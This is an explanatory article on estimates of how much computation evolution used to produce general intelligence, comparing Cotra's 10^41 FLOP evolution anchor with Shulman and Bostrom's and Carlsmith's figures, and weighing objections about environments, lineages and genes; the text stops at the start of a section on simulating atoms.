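# How much computation evolution needed to produce general intelligence, and how much cultural inheritance can save

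## What does it mean to count evolution as a search?

Biological evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence from nothing, and it did so without a designer. Since the 1970s, some AI researchers and philosophers have treated this as evidence about how hard it would be to build a machine with similar abilities. More recently, forecasters have estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to match what the nervous systems of all animals did, from the earliest neurons to modern humans. They compare this total with the number of operations used to train an AI system, which means adjusting its internal settings until it does a task well. The comparison treats evolution as a search for working designs, and the activity of animal brains as part of the computation that search required. The best-known total, about 10^41 operations, comes from *Forecasting TAI with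 biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy ("TAI" stands for transformative AI).

### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and once engineers had engines with enough power for their weight, they overtook biological flight within a few decades. Moravec thought AI lacked computing power, much as early aviation had lacked a suitable engine. He estimated that the computers of his day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. The comparison rests on the general principle that if nature contains a thing, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly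 difficult.

Not everyone accepted the part about power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy about a related paper, expresses doubt that the ideas then current would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It suggests that existing computers could probably do the job if programmed well enough. The example of flight shows that something is possible, but not how much of the remaining work depends on power and how much on design.

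The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises in *The Singularity*: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution needs no intelligence or forethought, so people, who have some of both, should in principle be able to work much faster. "Before long" here means within centuries, and only if no disaster or deliberate decision stops the work. An opponent can reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or enormous luck. Chalmers therefore adds to both premises that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which makes the dispute about luck a dispute about the first premise. He claims only that the argument makes a prima facie case.

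Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways to argue that engineers can create intelligence because evolution did. One, the *argument from problem difficulty*, says that a blind process found human intelligence, so the problem cannot be all that hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method or other. This argument also needs the premise that what was not hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers, and support for that premise has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that anyone who is optimistic enough about engineers does not need the evolutionary evidence.

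Their *argument from evolutionary algorithms* relies less on human ingenuity. Engineers would run an evolutionary process on computers, with as much selection as the relevant part of natural history contained, and expect comparable results. The extra premise here concerns hardware, and checking it requires counting the computation needed. Both arguments also assume that intelligence was reasonably easy for evolution to reach. The existence of humans can't establish this, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to consider the question.

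The flight comparison fits the argument from problem difficulty much better. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay against appeals to the brain's complexity, describes the opposite worry, that because billions of generations of birds went into the design, engineers might have to breed flying machines too, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers did not have to build aeroplanes that way. Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence resembles flight in this respect.

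They also disagree, often without noticing, about what engineers are trying to produce. By "AI" Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he uses separate names for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human. These definitions assume a single scale of intelligence. He reports that many researchers believe in a general intelligence that correlates with many separate abilities among people, but he grants that the correlation may fail in machines, and he shows that his argument also works with specific abilities. Shulman and Bostrom mean a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. They expect that no machine will be uniformly human-level, except perhaps a close copy of a brain, because software already far outperforms people in many fields.

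Cotra's target, transformative AI, is instead defined by its effects. According to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, a model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could meet this definition while remaining worse than people at many tasks, and a human-level system might not meet it if it cost too much to run. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, so a count of its operations is relevant to transformative AI only given an assumption about how much of the range of human abilities such a system needs.

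### How a blind search finds anything

An evolutionary search copies the current designs with small variations, tests the copies, keeps the ones that do better, and repeats the process with those. None of these steps requires anyone to understand why some designs do better. In nature, mutation and sexual reproduction supply the variation, and survival and reproduction are the test. On a computer, a programmer has to write the test, which is called the *fitness function*. To evolve a program that plays draughts, for instance, the programmer could start with a few hundred random programs, let them play each other, delete the worse half, and refill the population with altered copies of the rest.

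Selection had to build on partial successes, because there are far too many possible DNA sequences to try them all. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. DNA has four letters, so even 10^40 creatures, each with a different sequence, would exhaust only the possible sequences about 66 letters long. As Moravec explains, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, but a search that settles a few parts at a time faces that growth only within each stage. Suppose a design has 30 parts with ten candidates for each. Trying every combination takes 10^30 trials. Settling the parts three at a time takes ten rounds of 1,000 trials, or 10,000 altogether, plus some effort for planning. The result will probably be clumsier than the best possible design. The shortcut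 also works only where a half-finished design already does better than none, and nobody knows how far that is true of intelligence.

The computation a search needs is roughly the number of variants multiplied by the computation needed to test each one, and Shulman and Bostrom note that testing typically takes up most of it. Testing for intelligence is likely to take a great deal, because nobody can tell from a genome whether the brain it builds will be clever until that brain has grown, learned and dealt with some surroundings. So the search has an outer process, selection, which changes genomes across generations, and an inner one, learning, which changes the connections in a single brain during its life. Cotra describes evolution as having searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than that of all possible large brains. She thinks it may have optimised,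 among other things, the ability to learn from few examples.

This nesting explains why forecasters count nervous systems. Selection is just some animals leaving more offspring than others, and it does no arithmetic itself. Forecasters add up the brain activity behind all the seeing, moving and learning that animals did during their lifetimes, which serve as the test.

The results of the two processes have to be stored somewhere. Moravec describes DNA as one of the oldest stores. Animals, especially mammals, later became able to learn much of their behaviour after birth, so complexity could also accumulate in individual brains. Human culture is a third store. A genome changes only between generations, and what a brain has learned is lost at death unless others have learned it too, which culture allows them to do. Moravec thought culture grows by essentially the same method as genomes, by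 trying many possibilities, selecting the best and combining successes from different lines. Culture grows faster because people can often predict the results of simple trials and skip the bad ones.

### Putting a brain into FLOP

A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while *FLOP/s*, floating-point operations per second, measures speed (Shulman and Bostrom write this as FLOPS). A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can run at up to 10^14 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a V100 at full speed performs about 9 × 10^18 FLOP in a day. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, does the same work in about 22 seconds.

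Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so any estimate of their speed in those units needs an argument to support it. Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) summarises his investigation into what speed would be *enough* for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most models the signals that brain cells send each other and ignores whatever inside a cell does not affect those signals.

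1. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections, or synapses.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses every second.
3. At 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
4. Each neuron also "decides" whether to fire. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, this again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

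Carlsmith guesses that learning and the brain's other ways of signalling do not push the figure much beyond this range, though he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. He also scaled up from artificial networks that do part of the work of the retina or the visual cortex. Estimates based on the visual cortex ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and some based on the retina were as high as 10^20. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21.

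So the familiar 10^15 is Carlsmith's best guess at a sufficient speed, not a minimum, and he also finds speeds a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher or lower plausible. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better bridge might need fewer. The figure is also the speed for running a finished system, and doesn't include the computation needed to create one.

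Cotra's *lifetime anchor* is the simplest attempt at that expense. She supposes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity, and multiplies:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Fugaku at full speed would perform that much computation in about a month. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put the answer anywhere between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

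The calculation counts the computation in one brain's learning but not in the selection that shaped the newborn brain. Cotra was sceptical of the anchor, partly for this reason. Babies may be born with a grasp of faces, the structure of language or how objects behave, which machines have to acquire some other way. Machines also learn from far more data. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Cotra therefore placed her central estimate under this hypothesis about a thousand times higher, near 10^27 FLOP, which is why Epoch AI's guide gives 10^27 for the same anchor. Later evidence supports raising the estimate. Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the unadjusted figure, yet Epoch AI wrote in May 2022 that nobody had developed transformative AI.

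### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The number of operations evolution "used" may mean the number it performed, the number needed to simulate it, or the number an engineered search would need. These three quantities differ even for a single honeybee.

A honeybee's brain has just under a million neurons, and the work they do over the bee's life counts toward evolution's total computation. But neurons don't do computer arithmetic, so a figure in FLOP can only mean how much arithmetic would be enough to do what the bee's brain did. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is a sum of such guesses.

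The computation needed to simulate the bee depends on how much detail the simulation includes. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, a realistic model of its electrical behaviour takes 1,200,000, and still finer models take a thousand to ten thousand times more than that. Simulating one second of one bee's brain therefore takes about 10^9, 10^12 or at least 10^15 FLOP. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP is probably enough for a second of *human* thought. A faithful simulation also needs a body for the bee and a meadow for it to fly in, neither of which evolution had to simulate.

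An engineer who only wants intelligence may not need to simulate whole lifetimes or the natural environment. Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible that a good test could evaluate a design in far fewer operations than simulating its brain over a natural lifespan. An engineer could also select for intelligence alone, whereas much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save, and offered "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" as possibilities.

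Forecasts tend to use the historical count in place of the engineering requirement, because the count is the easiest of the three to estimate. Cotra does this knowingly. She believed there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on natural selection, such as smaller populations and less noisy tests, but she kept her central estimate at the historical figure, partly to allow for things the count might have missed. The count is an upper bound on the engineering requirement only if engineers can avoid more computation than they would need to replace whatever nature supplied to evolution, and if evolution did not also need unusual luck. Cotra gave about a 10% chance that the true requirement with 2020 methods was higher than her evolution hypothesis predicted.

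## How many operations did animal brains perform over evolutionary history?

An estimate of the total needs three numbers: how many neurons were alive at a typical moment, how long nervous systems have existed, and how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it would take to do the work of one neuron for one second. Multiplying them gives the total in FLOP. The two main estimates, one by Shulman and Bostrom and the other by Cotra, both do this calculation in a few lines. Most of the uncertainty is in the third number.

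### Counting insects

Shulman and Bostrom first narrow down which organisms matter. There are 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other similar single-celled organisms, but much of natural selection may have acted on the chemistry of cells, which engineers with electricity do not need to reinvent. If the ideas that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant history is less than a billion years long and the populations are far smaller. They count neurons rather than animals because testing a design means running its brain.

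Their calculation starts from insects and runs as follows.

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time.
2. Each insect gets the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 insect neurons. This is high on purpose. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand.
3. A further factor of ten allows for copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. The total is now 10^25 neurons.
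4. The simulation covers a billion years of evolution and finishes in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than life. That is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons in real time.
5. The last step multiplies by the cost of simulating a neuron, from 1,000 FLOP/s for the simple model to about 10^10 for the finest. Models that treat groups of neurons together cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

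Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, since 10^34 × 10^10 = 10^44, but the lower end does not. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron the result is 10^34, and getting 10^31 would require a thousandth of a FLOP/s per neuron. They may have made this error by subtracting the saving from group models twice, but this is a guess because they do not show their working.

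The correction strengthens one of their conclusions. They compare the range with the K computer, then the world's fastest at 10^16 FLOP/s, and say that even another century of growth in computing power would not close the gap. At the rate they quote, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, computing power would grow by 15 orders of magnitude in a century, to about 10^31 FLOP/s. That makes their claim only just true with the printed figure, but with 10^34 as the lower end, computing power would still be a thousand times too low.

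These figures are speeds, so they cannot be compared directly with Cotra's total. Multiplying them by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives roughly 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP. (The printed lower end would give 3 × 10^38.) The one-year deadline doesn't affect the total, because a simulation that took ten years would need a tenth of the speed.

### Counting worms

Cotra builds her estimate on nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms that live in soil and on the sea floor.

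1. Animals split from other organisms with complex cells about 600 million years ago, and nearly all animals have neurons. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.
2. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. She takes 10^21 as the average population over the whole period.
3. Each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. In support, she notes that *C. elegans*, a much-studied nematode, has about 7,500 synapses, so she is allowing slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.
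4. Together the worms perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s, and over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

At 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's worms would match the whole training run of Google's PaLM in a quarter of a second.

Cotra's numbers vary slightly between passages. She also describes the period as about a billion years, and elsewhere puts the rate at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Depending on which figures one uses, and without rounding the number of seconds, the total ranges from 6 × 10^40 to 3 × 10^41. This variation matters little compared with the other uncertainties.

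She chooses a worm because she concludes that the typical animal over evolutionary history was tiny. Today the largest and smallest brains contribute similar amounts of computation, since seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes. But for nearly all of evolutionary history there were few humans or none, while animals with tiny nervous systems were probably about as common as they are now.

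The comparison with humans is imprecise. Carlsmith's range, which Open Philanthropy published, implies that living humans together perform between 7 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP/s, or from under 1% of the nematodes' total to 70 times as much. The comparison also leaves out every animal between a worm and a human in size, including fish, which add a good deal to the total.

Cotra put a wide spread around 10^41. She first allowed for uncertainty about the length of the period, the population, the computation in a worm, and how AI designs compare with brains. She then multiplied by a second distribution, centred on no change, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards smaller totals. This second distribution covers uncertainty about how much computation researchers would need if evolution is the best guide, not about how much animals performed. She called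 this hypothesis "the one I have spent the least time thinking about" and expected that more research could easily improve the numbers.

### The estimates on one scale

The two calculations are easier to compare in *neuron-years*, where one neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. Using this unit avoids having to guess how long animals live, which for nematodes alone varies from three days to 15 years. The unit comes from Eukaryote Writes Blog's survey *How many neurons are there?*. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Cotra's report, commissioned the survey.

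The survey estimates a total of 1 to 7 × 10^32 neuron-years over evolutionary history. The low figure is a low estimate of the number of neurons alive today, 2.3 × 10^23, multiplied by the 470 million years since insects appeared. The high figure covers the past 540 million years and assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals.

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, and her 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The survey gives only neuron counts, so the table multiplies them by Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron.

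| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra | Eukaryote Writes Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 today |
| Length of history | 1 billion years | 10^16 seconds (about 320 million years) | 470 to 540 million years |
| Neuron-years | 10^34 | 10^32 | 1 to 7 × 10^32 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1 to 10^10 | 33 | 33 (from Cotra) |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 | 10^41 | 1 to 7 × 10^41 |

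Cotra's total is therefore just below the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range. It would wrongly appear to be near the top if compared with their printed range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, which gives speeds rather than totals.

With the simple neuron model, at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give 3 × 10^44 FLOP. This is about 3,000 times Cotra's total because they assume about 33 times as many neurons, 30 times as much computation per neuron, and a period three times as long.

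The neuron-year estimates from Cotra and Eukaryote Writes Blog agree closely, but this only weakly confirms them, because both use *C. elegans* as the standard nematode and both extrapolate from today's animals to past ones. Hardly any data exist to test that extrapolation. The survey found essentially nothing on the abundance of fish more than about 50,000 years ago.

### What newer animal counts change

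Shulman and Bostrom took their figure of 10^19 insects from a 1952 source, and it has held up surprisingly well. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined thousands of measurements from around 500 sites. They estimate that soils contain about 10^19 arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. Their count of arthropods above ground is less certain.

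About 95% of those soil arthropods are mites and springtails, which are mostly far smaller than a fruit fly and so probably have fewer neurons. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that a springtail has about 5,800 neurons, but nobody had counted them, and the estimate comes from scaling down a fruit fly by body size. If every mite and springtail has that many, and the other 5% have 10^5 each, soil arthropods have about 10^23 neurons, a tenth of Shulman and Bostrom's insect total. *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails* puts the world's springtails at only about 2 × 10^18, so most of the remaining animals must be mites, whose neuron count is even more of a guess.

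The extra factor of ten for other animals is roughly right, although the animals Shulman and Bostrom name contribute little. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog, copepods, birds and mammals each have well under 10^22 neurons in total. Nematodes (1.2 to 7.7 × 10^23) and fish (4 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23) contribute far more. Adding land arthropods brings the world's total to between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24. The same page also gives a higher total, 1 to 3 × 10^24, which does not match its summary. By either total, 10^25 looks too high.

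Cotra's estimate of 10^21 worms is more plausible than its source suggests. She took it from Reducing Suffering's *how many wild animals are there*, a web page whose author calls the figures "my own amateur estimates". Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther's *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* has since reported 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in the world's surface soils, based on their 2019 study. Eukaryote Writes Blog adds about 9 × 10^19 small animals, mostly nematodes, on the sea floor. Together these come to about half of Cotra's figure, without counting worms deeper in the soil. The size of her worm is also reasonable, since BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* gives fewer than 300 neurons for animals of this kind.

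Fish are a more serious problem for Cotra's total, because they have roughly 70 to 230 times as many neurons as all living humans, and a fish neuron may do much more computation than a worm neuron. Her figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, which has about 10^11 neurons, implies 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. That is 300 times her figure for a worm neuron, because a human neuron has a thousand or more synapses, compared with about 25 for a worm neuron.

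Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that vertebrates, nearly all of them fish, account for 1.5 to 5.3 × 10^31 neuron-years. If a fish neuron required as much computation as a human one, vertebrates alone would have performed 5 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 FLOP, or 50 to 170 times Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP for all animals. Fish neurons may well need less, but vertebrates would total less than 10^41 FLOP only if each neuron needed less than about 60 to 210 FLOP/s, depending on which neuron count is right. Cotra's total is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

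### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate starts from the simple neuron model, and all the new totals come from arithmetic.

| Estimate | Input changed | Original value | New value | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 3 × 10^44 | Neuron model | 1,000 FLOP/s | 1 to 10 (groups of neurons) | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
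| | Neuron model | 1,000 FLOP/s | 1.2 million (realistic electrical behaviour) | 4 × 10^47 |
| | Neuron model | 1,000 FLOP/s | 10^9 to 10^10 (finer detail) | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |
| | Population | 10^25 neurons | 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 | 1 to 3 × 10^43 |
| | Start date | 1 billion years ago | 540 million years ago | 2 × 10^44 |
| Cotra, 10^41 | Population | 10^21 nematodes | 10^20 to 10^22 | 10^40 to 10^42 |
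| | Start date | 10^16 seconds ago | 600 million to 1 billion years ago | 2 to 3 × 10^41 |
| | Operations per nematode | 10^4 FLOP/s | 750 to 750,000 | 8 × 10^39 to 8 × 10^42 |

The last row applies Carlsmith's method to a worm's 7,500 synapses, at 0.1 to 1 signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Both ranges are for human brains, and a worm's neurons may behave differently.

Moving the start date from 470 million to a billion years ago only about doubles the total number of operations. Population changes the total by a factor of ten to thirty in either estimate. The choice of neuron model can change it by a factor of ten billion, so better surveys of soil animals would not narrow the range much.

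Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation is enough to match a human brain can narrow the range. His 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, divided among 10^11 neurons, gives 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron. The most detailed models imply 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain, far above his range, and the least demanding imply 10^11 to 10^12, below it. Carlsmith's range gives an evolutionary total of 3 × 10^43 to 3 × 10^47 FLOP with Shulman and Bostrom's other inputs, and 3 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^46 with the neuron-years from Eukaryote Writes Blog. Both calculations treat every animal's neurons as comparable to a human's, which probably overstates the contribution of worms, mites and springtails.

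*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) avoids the neuron model by starting from energy instead. It obtains upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's total, but converting energy to computation requires its own assumptions.

### All animals or only our ancestors?

Cotra defines her hypothesis as the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, but in her calculation she calls the 10^21 worm-sized animals "our ancestors". They can't all have been, because 10^21 is roughly the number of nematodes alive today, across many species, and at any given time human ancestry ran through only a tiny part of the animal kingdom. The 10^41 estimate therefore covers computation by all animals, not just our ancestors.

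Whether to count all of these operations depends on what the other animals contributed to human intelligence. Once two species can no longer interbreed, a useful mutation in one cannot spread to the other. A beetle's brain affects which beetles reproduce, but the mutations selected this way could not spread to our ancestors. On this view, most of the 10^41 operations had nothing to do with producing human intelligence, and the total should cover only the populations our ancestors belonged to.

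However, counting only our ancestors' brains would probably understate the computation needed. Nobody watching 500 million years ago could have picked out the branch that would lead to humans. An engineer repeating the process would face the same problem and would probably have to run many branches that came to nothing. Other species also shaped the selection pressures on our ancestors, as predators, prey and competitors, so a simulation would need something to fill those roles.

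A rough calculation gives an idea of how much is at stake. It is arithmetic, not a published estimate. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at fewer than 10^7. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, ten million people perform 10^22 FLOP/s. Suppose that the ancestral population did the same amount at every earlier stage. For a worm-like ancestor, that would mean 10^18 individuals at Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s. For an ancestor with the brain of a zebrafish, about 5 million neurons, it would mean 2 × 10^11 individuals if their neurons needed as much computation as ours. Then:

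10^22 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^38 FLOP.

This is a thousandth of Cotra's figure. If only the last ten million years mattered, roughly the time since our line split from that of the gorillas, the multiplier would be 3 × 10^14 seconds and the total would be 3 × 10^36. The weakest assumption is the constant 10^22, because nobody knows how large the ancestral populations were. If they were typically a hundred times larger, the answer for the full period would be 10^40.

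Even with perfect data, the lineage-only total would be enough computation for a rerun only if the engineer knew which branch to follow. Otherwise, the computation needed depends on how often a branch succeeds. If one in a thousand branches of this size would have led to human-level intelligence, an engineer trying them one after another should expect to run about a thousand, which would bring the total back to 10^41 operations.

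## Should the count include bodies, genes and the environment?

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP counts only the computation done by nervous systems. In nature, soil, weather and other animals also tested how well brains worked, and anyone repeating evolution on a computer would need more computation to provide some substitute for them.

Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* illustrates the point with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training it meant simulating the board as well as running the program. Sempere thinks Cotra's omission could amount to many orders of magnitude, but he isn't sure how many. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, added that counting only neurons firing probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but that nobody knows how to make the neurons fire correctly without computing what the animals observed.

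Jennifer Lin raised a similar objection in an April 2022 review of the bio anchors report. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, she thinks a rerun of evolution would also need an environment that mimics the changing Earth, a range of possible brain designs similar to the range evolution explored, and enough of a simulated body to connect each brain to the environment. Given the state of virtual reality, she doesn't expect building such an environment to hold AI back, but she thinks running it could take a significant share of the total computation, though she gives no figure.

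The range of designs is a separate difficulty, because a search cannot find a suitable design outside that range, however much computation it uses. Lin points out that brains have a more complicated network of connections than the AI systems of 2020, and that a brain's structure can change during life. She doubts that anyone knows how to specify a range of designs that includes brains.

### One world or a world for every animal

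Sempere gives two reference points for the computation needed to simulate an environment. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, based on the processor and graphics card that one site recommends. A £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather and climate runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and even that simulates only the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt converted the Minecraft figure into a total, and did the same for an atmospheric model on an older machine, the Earth Simulator. The other rows in this table were calculated arithmetically.

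| What the computer simulates | Speed (FLOP/s) | Total over 10^16 seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| The atmosphere, on the Earth Simulator | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 |
| The atmosphere, on Sempere's supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 |
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| Surroundings for 10^21 animals at 10^6 FLOP/s each | 10^27 | 10^43 |
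| A Minecraft world for each of 10^21 animals | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 |

A single shared world adds almost nothing to Cotra's total. Ahuja and Schmidt's figures are imprecise, but not by enough to matter at this scale. They describe the period as a billion years, but their totals match 10^16 seconds, which is about a third of that. They also count the time the hardware runs, although they acknowledge that a simulation can run faster than real time. The Earth Simulator simulated a day of weather in 1,518 seconds, so it needed about 5 × 10^11 FLOP for each simulated second, roughly the same as Minecraft.

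The trouble is that a weather model contains nothing for a worm to eat. Nematodes live among grains of soil, and a world in which they could feed, move and compete would need detail on the scale of a worm wherever there are worms. The cost would then grow with the number of animals. If each of Cotra's 10^21 animals needed 10^6 FLOP/s for its body and immediate surroundings, the environment would take

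10^21 × 10^6 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^43 FLOP,

or a hundred times as much as the nervous systems. The 10^6 is only an illustration, but it is a modest one, since Minecraft needs 500,000 times as much.

Simulating the environment would take as much computation as simulating the brains if it needed 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, so one V100 graphics chip at full speed could handle 5,000 square metres. This would probably be plenty for landscape and weather, but much less adequate for the two million worms that, on Cotra's figures, share each square metre.

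The force of the objection depends on how much computation the surroundings need compared with the brain inside them. A private Minecraft world would add only 0.05% to the computation needed for a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. The same world would need ten times as much computation as a zebrafish's brain, if each of the fish's 5 million neurons does as much as a human neuron. It would need 50 million times as much as a worm's brain. The objection is therefore strongest against a total like Cotra's, which treats worms as the typical animal.

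Sempere also reports a rough scale from Misha Yagudin, another reviewer of his post. If the environment adds 10% to the total, the change is too small to matter given the precision of the estimate. If the environment takes as much computation as the brains, that is a concern. Ten times as much would make the original estimate a mistake, and 10^10 times as much would be a disaster. At 10^6 FLOP/s per worm, the ratio is a hundred, which would make the original estimate a mistake on this scale.

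### Would a simpler world do?

In her report, Cotra assumed that running the AI system would take far more computation than running whatever it trained on. This is plainly true for a system that learns from text or images, and she thought such material would probably be enough for transformative AI, though she wasn't confident. She also suggested that some abstract mathematical environments could take very little computation to run and still be rich enough to support highly intelligent agents. Even if training needed a detailed simulated world, she expected the agent to account for most of the computation. She based this on game-playing AI systems, which used about as much computation as the games themselves, and on the fact that larger systems could still learn more from the same games.

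Simulated worlds in which organisms evolve can already run on little computation. *Biomaker CA* (Randazzo and Mordvintsev, 2023) describes one that runs on graphics chips and consists of a flat grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Seeds have to grow into plant-like organisms, survive on scarce nutrients, and reproduce with variation. The simulation needs no molecules or weather, but its organisms are far from having brains, so it is weak evidence that an equally simple world would be enough for intelligence to evolve.

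Another reply is that an engineer can test a design in less than a lifetime, as Shulman and Bostrom suggested, which would save computation on the surroundings as well as the brain. Suppose a worm that naturally lives three days needed only a four-minute test, about a thousandth as long. The 10^43 FLOP for its surroundings would fall to 10^40, and the 10^41 for nervous systems would fall to 10^38, so the ratio between them would stay the same. The saving is also least certain for animals that learn a lot, because a short test may end before they have learned anything useful.

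Both replies are reasonable if the question is how much computation an engineered search would need, but they are less convincing as a defence of 10^41 as an upper bound. The evolutionary total is appealing as a bound because that much computation, in the conditions nature provided, is known to have produced general intelligence at least once. Nobody knows whether a simplified world with shortened tests would also produce it.

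Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they tried to find the simplest environment that could produce intelligence. They spent about 15 hours on it and made little progress. They considered including only the detail that human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microorganisms, which also affected human evolution. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and organisms, and so fewer mutations. Skipping long periods when little happened would save time, but only if one knew which periods mattered. They dropped the idea, partly because the answer would depend on speculation about what evolution might have needed, while the exercise was meant to start from what it actually took.

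### From genes to atoms

Copying genes would add little to the total. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 10^8 letters of DNA, so at one operation per letter, copying its genome once takes about 10^8 operations. At Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s, the brain of a worm that lives for three days performs about 2.6 × 10^9 operations. Copying the genome would therefore add about 4%, and much less for an animal with a larger brain.

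Simulating an animal's development from its genome could take far more computation. Cells produce the brain's wiring as they divide, move and exchange chemical signals, without a wiring diagram in the DNA, so a simulation needs some rule for generating that wiring. A simple rule might take very little computation, while one that followed the chemistry closely could take more than everything the finished brain does.

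*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by Meandering Moose, argues that the count should go down to molecules. When a person learns, the brain improves, so it makes sense to count what the brain does. Evolution changes DNA instead. An animal's thoughts affect evolution only through its chances of leaving offspring, and its heart, digestion and environment affect evolution in the same way, so on this view there is no reason to count neurons and leave out the rest.

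The post then estimates the cost of simulating every relevant atom.

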